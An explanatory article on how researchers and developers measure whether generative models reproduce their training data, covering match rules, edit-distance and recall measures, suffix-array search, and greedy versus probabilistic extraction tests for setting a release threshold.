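# Measuring how often generative models reproduce their training data, and when the rate should block a release

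## What regurgitation is and what a release gate decides

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images, music or code after training on very large collections of human work. Much of what they produce appears in no training document, but sometimes a model reproduces a passage, picture or song from its training data exactly or almost exactly. Computer scientists call this regurgitation. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft partly over it. The exhibits show OpenAI's GPT-4 continuing a *Times* investigation of New York's taxi trade for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) discusses these exhibits at length. A developer who could measure how often a model regurgitates could refuse to release one that does it too much, but much of the difficulty is in deciding what "how often"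 means.

### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "The dog barked at the", after which "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". A separate rule then picks one token and adds it to the sequence, and the calculation runs again.

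A model's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. Software works through the training text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that really came next, and changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* gives the example of a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, where training raises the probability of "people" after "There are few". Over a vast body of text, the model learns grammar, facts and style this way, and nothing in the procedure prevents it from also learning Austen's exact sentence.

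The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(last token | prompt, all earlier tokens)

Because the per-token probabilities are multiplied together, the chance of reproducing a passage falls quickly as the passage gets longer. A passage of 50 tokens is roughly 37 words (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*). If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, it has about one chance in a quadrillion of reproducing the whole passage. At 0.9 per token the chance is about one in 194, and at 0.99 it is 60 percent. So a model reliably reproduces a particular long passage only when it gives nearly every token in it a probability close to 1.

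The rule for picking tokens also matters. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Many products instead draw each token at random according to the probabilities. Suppose every token of a 50-token passage has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding prints the passage every time, while random sampling prints it about once in 194 attempts. Now suppose 49 of the tokens have probability 0.99, but the remaining one has 0.4 and an incorrect token has 0.5 at that point. Greedy decoding picks the incorrect token and never prints the exact passage, while random sampling prints it about one time in four. Much of the early research used only greedy decoding and, as Lemley and Cooper point out, missed copies that repeated sampling finds.

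Many image generators instead start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a caption, but they produce copies too. When researchers gave Stable Diffusion only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", it returned a slightly grainy version of a photograph of her from its training set.

### Base models and chat products

The long first round of training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It will extend the opening of a novel, but it may follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. To turn the base model into a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, the developer trains it further on a smaller, curated dataset so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. The developer then adds hidden instructions that precede the user's message, filters on inputs and outputs, and tools such as web search.

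A filter may catch a memorized passage after the model generates it, and a chat model may refuse to recite a song. These protections can fail, and they last only as long as the developer runs the system. Some companies, including Meta, publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can choose the decoding rule, train the model further and leave out the filters. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a figure of over six million downloads in one month for a single version of Meta's Llama 3. A low regurgitation rate in a chat product is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave once its weights are public, and the developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them.

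### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

People use "memorized" to mean several things, and Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote partly to distinguish them. They treat memorization as a property of the model, whose weights hold information about a specific training example, so that the model gives that example unusually high probability. Their test is whether someone could get a near-exact copy of a substantial part of the example out of the model by any means, including means nobody has yet devised.

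A model regurgitates when it outputs a verbatim or near-verbatim copy of memorized training data, whether or not the user wanted one. Extraction means deliberately prompting a model to do this. Every successful extraction therefore involves regurgitation, but regurgitation can also happen without extraction, as when a student asks for help with an essay and receives somebody else's paragraph.

Sources define "regurgitation" and "memorization" differently. Lemley and Cooper use "regurgitation" only for copies that nobody was trying to get. A wider sense, which also includes copies that users sought, is more practical for measurement because conversation logs record the output but seldom what the user wanted. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a policy research group, treats memorization as something that occurs in the output and calls it rare relative to the size of modern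 training sets. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists eight or nine definitions of memorization, depending on how one counts the variants.

If memorization happens only in outputs, a model that nobody has prompted has memorized nothing, and the blame for a copy shifts towards whoever wrote the prompt. OpenAI argued roughly this about the *Times* exhibits, which it called misuse and not typical of its users. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the lawsuit by asking why nobody sues the manufacturer of a toothpick. He argued that if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and convert the length to binary and then to English, you can read today's *New York Times* off it.

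The analogy is weak because the measuring instructions would have to contain the newspaper, while a prompt to a language model can contain far less of the text it produces. Lemley and Cooper describe an experiment in which a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was enough for Llama 3.1 70B to generate a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book. The snippet was far too short to have supplied that text. The same procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, a novel that was also in the training data, produced plausible prose but no copy. This second result is weaker evidence than the first, since a model can contain a passage that a given procedure fails to extract. But the difference between the two results is hard to explain if the model is a neutral instrument from which a clever user can get any text.

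OpenAI's objection still holds as a point about frequency. A model might have memorized a novel but never print a page of it if no one types its first line. How often copies reach people who were not looking for them is a separate question, which Lemley and Cooper describe as poorly understood and little studied.

A recognizable output is not necessarily a copy. Someone used OpenAI's DALL·E 3 to make a picture of Darth Vader after a bicycle accident in Telford. Vader is recognizable, but the training data contained no such picture, and Cooper and Grimmelmann do not count the output as memorization. The match rule determines how close an output must be to the training data to count.

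### Verbatim text from other sources

A model can also output verbatim text without having memorized it. A chat product with web search sends a query to a search engine, adds the text of the top results to the model's prompt, and generates an answer from that prompt. The answer can then repeat three paragraphs of a news story from one of the retrieved pages. To the user, this looks identical to regurgitation, according to PPC Land, a trade publication covering digital advertising. The parties to the *Times* case distinguish the two. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) names "grounding", the use of retrieved articles, separately from regurgitation. In its October 2026 brief, OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing pretraining with ChatGPT's browsing feature, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The difference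 matters to developers because retraining the model does nothing about text that comes from a search engine.

A model's output can also match its training data because the prompt contained the text. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open chat model, using 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in that data. The model repeated both sets at the same rate, so a tester who scored only the training passages could have mistaken instruction-following for memorization. Prompts can also supply text less obviously. For instance, a detailed summary of a scene may include some of the author's own phrases, which is one of Cooper's objections to a recent study of books and fine-tuned models.

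Anyone counting regurgitation therefore has to turn web search off or save what it returned, and discard any match with text that was already in the model's context. A test can still begin with a real passage from a book, but only the text the model adds to it counts.

### Who a copy can harm

The harm depends on what the model copies. Copying books, articles, lyrics or pictures raises copyright issues, and Lemley and Cooper put the number of pending lawsuits over generative AI at more than one hundred, with a growing share about outputs. Copying personal records raises privacy issues. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on patient data and then releases the model, leaving the records open to an attacker. Reproducing a single record once can do the damage. Code can raise both problems, because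 a programming assistant might print a company's private source file, a password left in one, or open-source code without the licence terms that should accompany it. Later training does not reliably remove such material. Xiong and colleagues report that in code-completion models, examples memorized during fine-tuning often persisted after further training on human feedback.

### The four parts of a release gate

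A release gate is a test, fixed in advance, whose result determines whether a developer releases a model, changes it before release, or withholds it. It needs a quantity to measure, a procedure for measuring it, a threshold, and an action to take when the result crosses the threshold.

The quantity might be the share of conversations that contain a copied run of at least 50 tokens. The procedure has to be specified in detail. Cooper and colleagues break an extraction procedure into five components: the model, the decoding rule, the rule for choosing prompts, the score that each passage receives, and the rule that turns a score into a verdict. Changing any of them may change the result. A procedure for a gate would also specify the query budget, meaning the number of attempts a tester or user is assumed to make, and whether the filters are on.

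A release threshold is easier to state than to justify. The action a developer takes when a model exceeds it is easier to overlook. The developer might remove repeated documents from the training data and retrain, add an output filter, offer the model only as a hosted product, or shelve it. This choice affects how the rate should be measured. Adding a filter means repeating the measurement with the filter running, but if the developer plans to publish the weights, the filter should be off throughout.

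Larkspur is an invented model whose developer has written a release gate that reads in full: "We will not release if the regurgitation rate exceeds 0.1 percent." The developer has two sets of results. One comes from a million ordinary conversations with 50,000 trial users. For the other, testers gave Larkspur the openings of 10,000 passages from its training data and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original text. The numbers are also invented.

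| What counts as a copy | Prompts | Out of | Copies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens in a row, exact | Ordinary conversations | 1,000,000 conversations | 40 | 0.004% |
| 20 tokens in a row, exact | Ordinary conversations | 1,000,000 conversations | 900 | 0.09% |
| 50 tokens in a row, exact | Ordinary conversations | 50,000 users | 38 | 0.076% |
| Next 50 tokens, exact | Passage openings, greedy decoding | 10,000 passages | 120 | 1.2% |
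| Next 50 tokens, up to five changed | Passage openings, greedy decoding | 10,000 passages | 210 | 2.1% |
| Next 50 tokens, exact | Passage openings, 100 random samples each | 1,000,000 outputs | 9,000 | 0.9% |
| Next 50 tokens, exact, at least once | Passage openings, 100 random samples each | 10,000 passages | 310 | 3.1% |

Larkspur passes on the first three rows and fails on the other four. The highest rate is 775 times the lowest, although the model's weights are the same in every row. The last two rows describe the same million outputs, but one rate is per output and the other is based on how many passages came out at least once. The gate has no result until the developer specifies what counts as a copy, which prompts are used, and what the rate is a fraction of. Fixing these choices beforehand prevents the developer from choosing them afterwards to make Larkspur pass or fail.

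Even a fully specified rate doesn't show how the reproduced passages are spread across works. If all 120 passages in the fourth row come from one novel, its author has a complaint that the 1.2 percent rate does not reflect. A low rate can also amount to many documents when the training set is large. Meta once cited a memorization rate of about one percent for an earlier language model, and the U.S. Copyright Office replied that one percent may not be trivial when the training set holds over 200 million documents.

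Published figures vary more than Larkspur's. Some estimates put the share of training sequences that language models memorize between 0.1 and 10 percent, and Lemley and Cooper stress that these estimates depend on the extraction method, the model and the data. OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim copies in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Both can be right because the estimates measure a share of training text, while OpenAI's figure is a share of conversations.

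## When an output counts as a copy

A match rule decides in advance which outputs count as copies. OpenAI's figure of 24 verbatim copies in 20 million conversations depends on what its expert counted as a copy. The longest passages in the case were 29 and 43 words long, according to PPC Land. Researchers usually require at least 50 matching tokens, or roughly 37 words, so most would count the 43-word passage but not the 29-word one.

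### Exact runs of tokens

Under the simplest rule, an output is a copy if it shares a long enough unbroken run of tokens with the training data. The minimum length matters a great deal because people who have never read each other's prose still use many of the same phrases, such as "at the end of the day", and a model that has only learned English will use them too.

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) collected sentences that never appear whole in the training data of three open models, and searched that data for the longest run each sentence shared with it. These accidental runs averaged between 6.5 and 8 tokens, and the longest was 49. A limit of 50 tokens would have excluded all of them, the longest by one token.

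A shorter minimum match length lets in more text that a model could have predicted without memorizing it. Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 percent of Wikipedia passages from its training data. The false-positive rate, measured on articles from after the training cutoff, was 1.84 percent, about a quarter as high. With 50 tokens, the model matched only 0.74 percent of the training passages, but the false-positive rate was close to zero.

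The 50-token threshold is a convention. It matches the standard test, which prompts a model with the first half of a 100-token training passage and checks whether it produces the second half. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues) calls 50 tokens the minimum that the field tends to accept. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the convention has lasted because an exact match of that length is so unlikely without memorization that researchers accept it as evidence even when they cannot see the training data.

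Other studies have used 32 tokens or 50 characters (only about nine words), so a length of "50" is ambiguous without a unit. Token counts also vary between models, because each model family divides text in its own way. Barmina and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring every output in Llama 2 tokens.

A 50-token minimum also misses some of the worst leaks. A password or phone number is only a few tokens long, and a haiku is not much longer. Developers worried about these have to search for them directly. Some long matches are also worthless, such as when a model repeats "I'm sorry" thirty times. Barmina and colleagues exclude such loops from their count of long matches.

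### Allowing small differences

An exact-match rule does not count an output as a copy if even one token is wrong. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave Llama 1 13B the start of the sentence in *The Great Gatsby* about Tom and Daisy's carelessness. With greedy decoding, the model continued it correctly until the end of the test passage, where it put an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so the output is not a copy under an exact-match rule.

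Edit distance handles such cases. It is the smallest number of single-token changes that turns one text into the other. In the usual version, Levenshtein distance, a change can be a substitution, an insertion or a deletion. Here is a small example, with whole words in place of tokens:

- Original: the old man closed the gate
- Output: the man closed the iron gate

Deleting "old" and inserting "iron" turns the original into the output, and no single change would do it, so the distance is 2. A simpler measure, Hamming distance, compares the texts position by position and counts the mismatches. It gives 4 here, because the missing "old" shifts the next three words by one position. Hamming distance therefore works poorly when a model drops a word early in a passage and then copies the rest perfectly.

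Edit distance means little except as a share of the text's length. Two edits in six words is 33 percent, while two in 50 tokens is 4 percent. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rule Google applies to its Gemma models. Testers run the standard test on about a million training samples and call a sample "exactly memorized" if every token matches and "approximately memorized" if the edit distance is at most 10 percent. That allows five edits in 50 tokens if the unit is the token. The wording could also mean characters, in which case substituting one long name could use up half the allowance.

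Counting near-copies can raise the measured rate considerably. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages with greedy decoding, the rate rose from 0.61 percent for exact copies to 1.62 percent with up to five edits. On articles from after the training cutoff, it stayed near zero at every tolerance, so chance resemblance does not explain the increase. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, they found 1,606 passages that qualified only when near-copies counted. For 1,289 of these, the model could not have produced the exact text under the sampling rule they used. The differences they describe are mostly in spelling, punctuation and spacing, such as a space after a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest the model may have trained on several editions of the book.

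Allowing up to five edits between an output and its source does little harm to the measurement when the text is a novel. In a medical record, those edits may change the digits of a phone number, so the output is counted as leaking a number the model never produced.

### Near-verbatim recall for long outputs

A 50-token window does not suit an output of sixty pages, in which the model may skip a paragraph and carry on copying. Ahmed and colleagues devised a measure called near-verbatim recall to compare outputs of this length with whole books. It works in four steps:

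1. Find the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then do the same with the text on either side of it, and so on until no shared runs are left.
2. Join neighbouring runs if no more than 2 words separate them, and discard anything shorter than 20 words.
3. Join again across gaps of up to 10 words, and discard anything shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matched words that remain and divide by the number of words in the book.

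The gaps must also be nearly the same size in both texts, which keeps the procedure from joining unrelated passages. Words inside a gap never count as matched.

Suppose an output matches a novel for 60 words, changes one, matches 30 more, rewrites seven and then matches another 45. The first round of joining produces a block of 90 matched words and leaves the 45 separate. The second round bridges the seven rewritten words to produce a block of 135 matched words, which is long enough to keep. If the novel has 90,000 words, the recall is 0.15 percent.

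Ahmed and colleagues made the measure strict because they would rather miss a real copy than count a false one. A 99-word poem reproduced perfectly scores zero. Passages reproduced in the wrong order can also go uncounted, because the matched blocks have to follow the order of the book.

Barmina and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, dividing by the length of the output instead of the length of the source. A 100-word output taken entirely from a 100,000-word book scores 0.1 percent when divided by the book's length and 100 percent when divided by its own. They also use smaller minimum match lengths for shorter outputs, so a four-word match can count in a ten-word reply. Anyone comparing two published recall figures should first check which length each one divides by.

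### Near-copies that slip past exact matching

In 2022, much of the research on memorization and at least one commercial product still relied on exact matching. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues tested what happens when software prevents exact copying. They used the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte dataset. Whenever the next token would have completed a 10-token run common in the Pile, their software excluded that token and chose another.

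The outputs often remained recognizable copies. The model would misspell a word, change the spacing or write "&" for "and", and then continue the memorized passage. A small slip barely changes the context, so the memorized continuation is still the most probable one. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, also produced a near copy despite having a filter against long exact matches. After a prompt with French variable names, it wrote a famous function from the video game *Quake* with the names translated and the logic intact.

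Ippolito and colleagues counted an output as a near-copy if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. By this rule, the models had memorized up to twice as many passages as exact matching found. But the researchers chose 0.75 by looking at examples, and they warned that it could count too many passages or too few.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, compared the meanings of texts. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a similarity score, which is 1 for identical texts. Barbero and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that open a user's turn, then searched its fine-tuning data for the example closest to the text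 it generated.

One output was a multiple-choice arithmetic problem that also appeared in the training set, with the same right answer but mostly different wrong answers. The embedding score was 0.986, but the string similarity was only 0.699, well under the usual cutoff of 0.9. String similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. Across 100,000 outputs, string matching found almost no memorization. Barbero and colleagues estimate that it undercounts memorization at least tenfold compared with embeddings.

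That factor is hard to apply to books or private records. Barbero and colleagues wanted to know whether someone could recover valuable training data from a model. For that purpose, an arithmetic problem with new wrong answers is as good as the original, but few people would call it a near-verbatim copy. The cutoff is also delicate, because they chose 0.95 by reading samples and the average output already scored 0.892 against its closest training example. Before borrowing the rule, a developer would need to know how often two arithmetic problems with no common origin score above 0.95.

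### Searching trillions of tokens

In the standard test, the tester knows which passage to compare with the output. In an ordinary conversation, the copied text could come from anywhere in the training data. Reading trillions of tokens for every output would take too long, so testers usually search the data with an index called a suffix array.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) explains the suffix array with the word "banana". Its suffixes are "banana", "anana", "nana", "ana", "na" and "a". Sorted alphabetically, they become "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", and the suffix array is the list of their starting positions: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3. Suffixes that begin with "an" are next to each other in this order, so a program can find every occurrence of "an" by checking the middle of the list and discarding half at each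 step. For a text of six trillion tokens, this takes about 43 steps.

At eight bytes per token, a suffix array for six trillion tokens needs about 48 terabytes of storage. Infini-gram, a search engine built on suffix arrays, works at this scale, and OLMoTrace uses it to trace a single model response to matching training documents. Barmina and colleagues wrote SimpleTrace, an open-source tool that does this for large batches of texts. Their index of the roughly six trillion tokens behind OLMo 3 takes up 52 terabytes and took 60,000 to 70,000 CPU hours to build, or seven to eight years on one processor. Once the index was built, SimpleTrace traced 64 texts in 7.4 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for the team's own reconstruction of OLMoTrace.

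For each token of an output, SimpleTrace finds the longest run starting there that occurs anywhere in the corpus. It then keeps the rarest runs, judged by how common their individual tokens are, with 13 kept for an output of 256 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run it keeps, and joins overlapping runs only if the joined text also occurs in the corpus. In a validation on 360 queries taken from the indexed documents, it found the exact text every time.

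A suffix array finds only exact runs, but it can still help find near-copies. If a model changes one name in a long passage, the search returns the runs before and after the name and their source document, and the developer can then measure the edit distance to that document. A thorough paraphrase has no exact run long enough to identify its source. SoftMatcha 2, a newer search tool, tolerates substituted, inserted and missing words. The MinHash method is mainly for finding near-duplicates within a corpus.

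The search also requires the training data. Developers have their own, but outsiders usually have to search a snapshot of the web instead, so they miss copies of anything the snapshot lacks.

### Pictures and music

One way to compare two images is to subtract one from the other pixel by pixel and average the squared differences. This method can miss copies and also match unrelated images. If a fine checkerboard moves one square to the side, every pixel flips between black and white, although the picture looks the same. Two unrelated photographs of fog come out as close matches because both are nearly the same grey.

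The alternative is to have a neural network reduce each image to a list of features and compare the lists, much as Barbero and colleagues did with text. The similarity score can stay high after cropping or a change of brightness, but it may also be high for two photographs of the Eiffel Tower taken independently by different people. Ippolito and colleagues note that research on recovering training images has used both pixel and feature similarity, and that one early study counted a recovered image as a success if a human worker could identify it.

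Sound raises the same difficulty. Comparing two waveforms directly fails if the copy is slightly faster or higher in pitch. Comparing melodies avoids this problem but can also flag songs that aren't copies, since many blues songs share a structure. Music also has two things to copy, the recording and the composition. A model that sings an existing tune in a new voice has reproduced only the composition, and a comparison of the sound alone may miss the copy.

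A cutoff that works for portraits may be useless for logos, so people have to check it on the collection in question. A sensible procedure is to draw pairs from every range of scores and have people judge them without seeing the scores. Suppose 1,000 pairs score above 0.95 and another 10,000 score between 0.90 and 0.95, and judges call 95 percent of a sample from the first group copies and 30 percent of a sample from the second. A cutoff of 0.95 would then produce only about 50 false alarms, but it would catch about 950 copies and miss about 3,000. Checking only the pairs above the cutoff would not reveal the missed copies.

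### One example under every rule

Suppose the training data contains this sentence from an invented novel: "The tide had taken the causeway by the time the ferry came in, and nobody on the quay would look at Marian, who stood with one suitcase and her father's dog and waited for somebody to say that the house on the point was still hers and the lamp lit." It has 50 words, each counted here as one token for simplicity.

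A model produces three outputs. The first is a sentence from the training data with "Helen" in place of "Marian". The second is a stock legal phrase that also appears in the training data: "This agreement shall be governed by and construed in accordance with the laws of the State of New York." The third paraphrases the sentence about Marian: "When the ferry docked, the sea had already covered the causeway. No one on the quay met Marian's eye. She stood there with a suitcase and her father's dog, waiting to hear that the house on the point still belonged to her and that its lamp was burning."

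The table also includes a rule from the New York litigation. According to PPC Land, the *Times* and the *Daily News* plaintiffs seek judgment without a trial only where 80 percent of three-word sequences match and the texts share a run of sixteen words.

| Rule | Changed name | Legal phrase | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact run of 10 tokens | Copy (28) | Copy (19) | No (6) |
| Exact run of 50 tokens | No (28) | No (19) | No (6) |
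| 50 tokens, up to 10% edits | Copy (1 edit) | Too short to test | No (roughly 30 edits) |
| 80% of three-word sequences and a 16-word run | Copy (94%, 28) | Copy (100%, 19) | No (17%, 6) |
| BLEU above 0.75 | Copy (0.95) | Copy (1.0) | No (0.22) |
| Near-verbatim recall, 100-word minimum | No (49 words) | No (19 words) | No |
| Embedding score of 0.95 or more | Almost certainly | Copy | Possibly |

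Most readers would call the Helen sentence a copy, but it doesn't count as one under the customary 50-token exact rule, or under near-verbatim recall unless the copying continues beyond the sentence. The 10 percent rule works best here because it counts the sentence as a copy but not the paraphrase.

The minimum length excludes the legal phrase only because the phrase is short. A complete software licence runs to hundreds of words and would pass every test in the table. When Barmina and colleagues had a model called Comma generate text without a prompt, about half of the long matches they inspected were licences and code. A longer minimum would not help. A better approach is to count how many times the matched text occurs in the training data. Barmina and colleagues report separate figures for runs that occur only once, and a developer could do the same to keep stock phrases out of the main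 rate.

The paraphrase follows the original clause by clause, and a novelist might well object to it. Only the embedding rule could detect it, but that rule could also flag two newspapers' independent reports of the same fire, so a developer who wants to count paraphrases will need people to read the flagged passages.

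## Testing a model with passages from its training data

Once a developer has chosen a match rule, the simplest way to look for copies is to give the model the beginning of a training passage and see whether it produces the rest. Researchers call this discoverable extraction. Most published memorization rates come from some version of it, including many that developers report when they release a model.

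### The standard test

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of 100-token passages from the training data.
2. Split each passage into a prefix (the first 50 tokens) and a suffix (the last 50).
3. Give the model the prefix and have it generate 50 tokens with greedy decoding.
4. Compare those tokens with the suffix. Under the strictest rule, all 50 have to match.
5. Divide the number of passages that match by the number tested.

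The test measures the share of training passages that the model reproduces under conditions that make copying unusually likely, since few users type 50 tokens of a document that the model has seen. The test also suits base models better than chat models, which may comment on a passage instead of continuing it.

Testers use a sample because testing every passage in the training data would take too long. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) estimated that one graphics processor would need over 30 years to run the test on all of the Pile, so they used samples of 50,000 to 100,000 passages.

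Even with a sound match rule, the standard test can miss copies because it compares each output only with the suffix of the same passage. When many documents share an opening, the model may copy the continuation from a different one. For passages that appeared about 100 times in the training data, Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8 percent of outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6 percent appeared somewhere in the data.

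### Model size, repetition and prefix length

Carlini and colleagues studied what makes a model more likely to reproduce a passage from its training data. They tested the four GPT-Neo models. The smallest has 125 million weights, and the largest, also known as GPT-J, has 6 billion.

Heavily repeated passages are rare, so a random sample would contain too few of them to study repetition. The researchers instead collected equal numbers of passages from each range of repetition counts. For example, they collected 1,000 passages that appeared six to eight times in the training data and 1,000 that appeared 724 to 861 times. They did this for passage lengths from 50 to 500 tokens.

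On this sample, a model with ten times as many weights reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies in the training data. The rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 5 copies to 50 added about as much as going from 50 to 500. The rate also rose with longer prefixes. GPT-J completed 33 percent of the passages after a 50-token prefix and 65 percent after a 450-token one.

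These percentages are far above the share of the Pile that the models memorized, because the sample weights a passage with 800 copies the same as one with seven. To estimate the overall share, the researchers used a random sample. Given 950 tokens of prefix, GPT-J completed 7 percent of passages and the smallest model 4 percent. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had trained on different data, completed 2 percent, so some of this text must be easy to predict. After allowing for that, Carlini and colleagues concluded that GPT-J had memorized at least 1 percent of the Pile.

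An earlier attack on GPT-2, which did not start from training passages, found about 600 memorized examples, or 0.00000015 percent of the training data. The models and data were different, but most of the gap between the earlier and later results comes from the method. The earlier team confirmed its examples by hand, so its figure is only a lower bound.

The effect of prefix length makes a release gate hard to design. A passage that the model reproduces only when given 450 tokens of the original is unlikely to reach a user by accident, so testing with long prefixes overstates the everyday risk, but short prefixes miss some memorized text. Carlini and colleagues suggested that companies could reduce extraction by limiting prompt length, which is hardly practical now that people routinely paste whole reports into chatbots.

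A developer also cannot predict a new model's rate from its size. Meta trained its OPT family of models on deduplicated data that partly overlapped with the Pile. The 66-billion-weight OPT model reproduced a smaller fraction of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has about one five-hundredth as many weights. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether this was because Meta prepared its data more carefully or because it used a different mix of data.

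### From a yes or no to a probability

Greedy decoding produces one output for each prefix, so the test can only record a passage as extracted or not extracted. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, by Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), shows that this can hide a substantial chance of extraction. In one of its examples, Pythia 12B, an open model also trained on the Pile, reproduced the first 36 tokens of a suffix but ranked the correct next token second. Greedy decoding took the top-ranked token instead and never returned to the original text, so the passage counted as not extracted. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole suffix.

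Another example is a Wikipedia article about a Japanese handball player. With greedy decoding, the model placed him in the 1984 Olympics instead of the 1988 Games, but it still had a 9 percent chance of generating the exact text.

Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes-or-no result with the probability, p, that the model generates the exact suffix when given the prefix. p is the product of the suffix's token probabilities, which depend on the sampling rule. Hayes and colleagues mostly used top-k sampling with k set to 40, which keeps the 40 most probable tokens at each step, scales their probabilities up to add to 1, and draws one. If the top 40 tokens have a combined probability of 0.95 and the correct token has 0.76, its scaled probability is 0.76 ÷ 0.95, or 0.80. If the correct token falls outside the top 40 at any step, p is zero.

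Testers can calculate p without generating anything. When a language model processes a text, it calculates a prediction for the next token at every position. So the tester feeds in all 100 tokens of the passage, looks up the probability the model gave each of the last 50, applies the sampling rule and multiplies the resulting probabilities. (The software adds logarithms instead, since a product of so many small numbers can exceed the precision of the computer's arithmetic.) Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, point out that this takes only a single pass through the model, which makes it faster than the greedy test with its 50 steps of generation. Testers can also use the output of that pass to calculate p for other sampling rules and other ways of splitting the passage. The method requires access to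 the model's probabilities, which developers have and customers of a chat product usually don't.

To check the shortcut calculation, Hayes and colleagues had Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. Copies appeared about as often as the calculation predicted.

### How many attempts it takes

If each attempt starts afresh from the same prefix, the chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one copy is therefore

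1 − (1 − p)^n

To reach a chosen chance q, the number of attempts has to be at least log(1 − q) ÷ log(1 − p).

Llama 1 13B ended the *Great Gatsby* sentence about Tom and Daisy with an ellipsis, so the greedy test recorded a failure. Under top-k sampling, that version has a probability of 0.1477 and the exact suffix has 0.1431, a difference of less than half a percentage point.

The model produces the exact suffix with probability 0.1431, or about once in seven attempts on average. A 95 percent chance of getting it at least once takes 20 attempts, since 0.8569^20 is about 0.046. Two other versions, both nearly identical to the original, have probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671. Each attempt can produce only one of the three versions, so their probabilities can be added to give a 0.3579 chance of getting any of them. At that rate, seven attempts give a 95 percent chance of getting at least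 one.

These formulas reconcile rates that seem to contradict each other. Larkspur, the invented model from the first section, had a rate of 0.9 percent when testers counted outputs and 3.1 percent when they counted passages that the model reproduced at least once in 100 samples. Over the 10,000 passages, the first rate estimates the average of p, and the second estimates the average of 1 − (1 − p)^100. Larkspur's developer could have calculated both averages from 10,000 passes through the model, without generating a million outputs.

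Hayes and colleagues call a passage extractable if the chance of at least one copy in n attempts reaches a level that the tester has chosen. They applied this to 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a collection of company correspondence in the Pile:

| Model | Greedy rate | Passages with any chance of coming out |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The right-hand column is an upper limit, because it includes passages that would take an impractical number of attempts to produce and text that the model might have predicted without memorizing it. It also depends on the sampling rule. About nine in ten of the passages scored zero for Pythia 2.8B only because some token was not among the 40 most likely.

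The greedy rate can also be too high. A user who tries only once or twice will see fewer copies than it suggests, while someone who tries thousands of times will see more. For Pythia 2.8B, if a tester counts only passages with at least an even chance of being generated at least once, it takes about 17 attempts per passage for the share of such passages to reach the greedy rate of 1.3 percent. If the tester requires a 99.9 percent chance, it takes 169 attempts.

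The greedy test can also rank two models in the wrong order, which is a more serious problem for a developer choosing between them. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate on the Enron emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B. But when Hayes and colleagues accounted for repeated attempts, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of attempts they compared.

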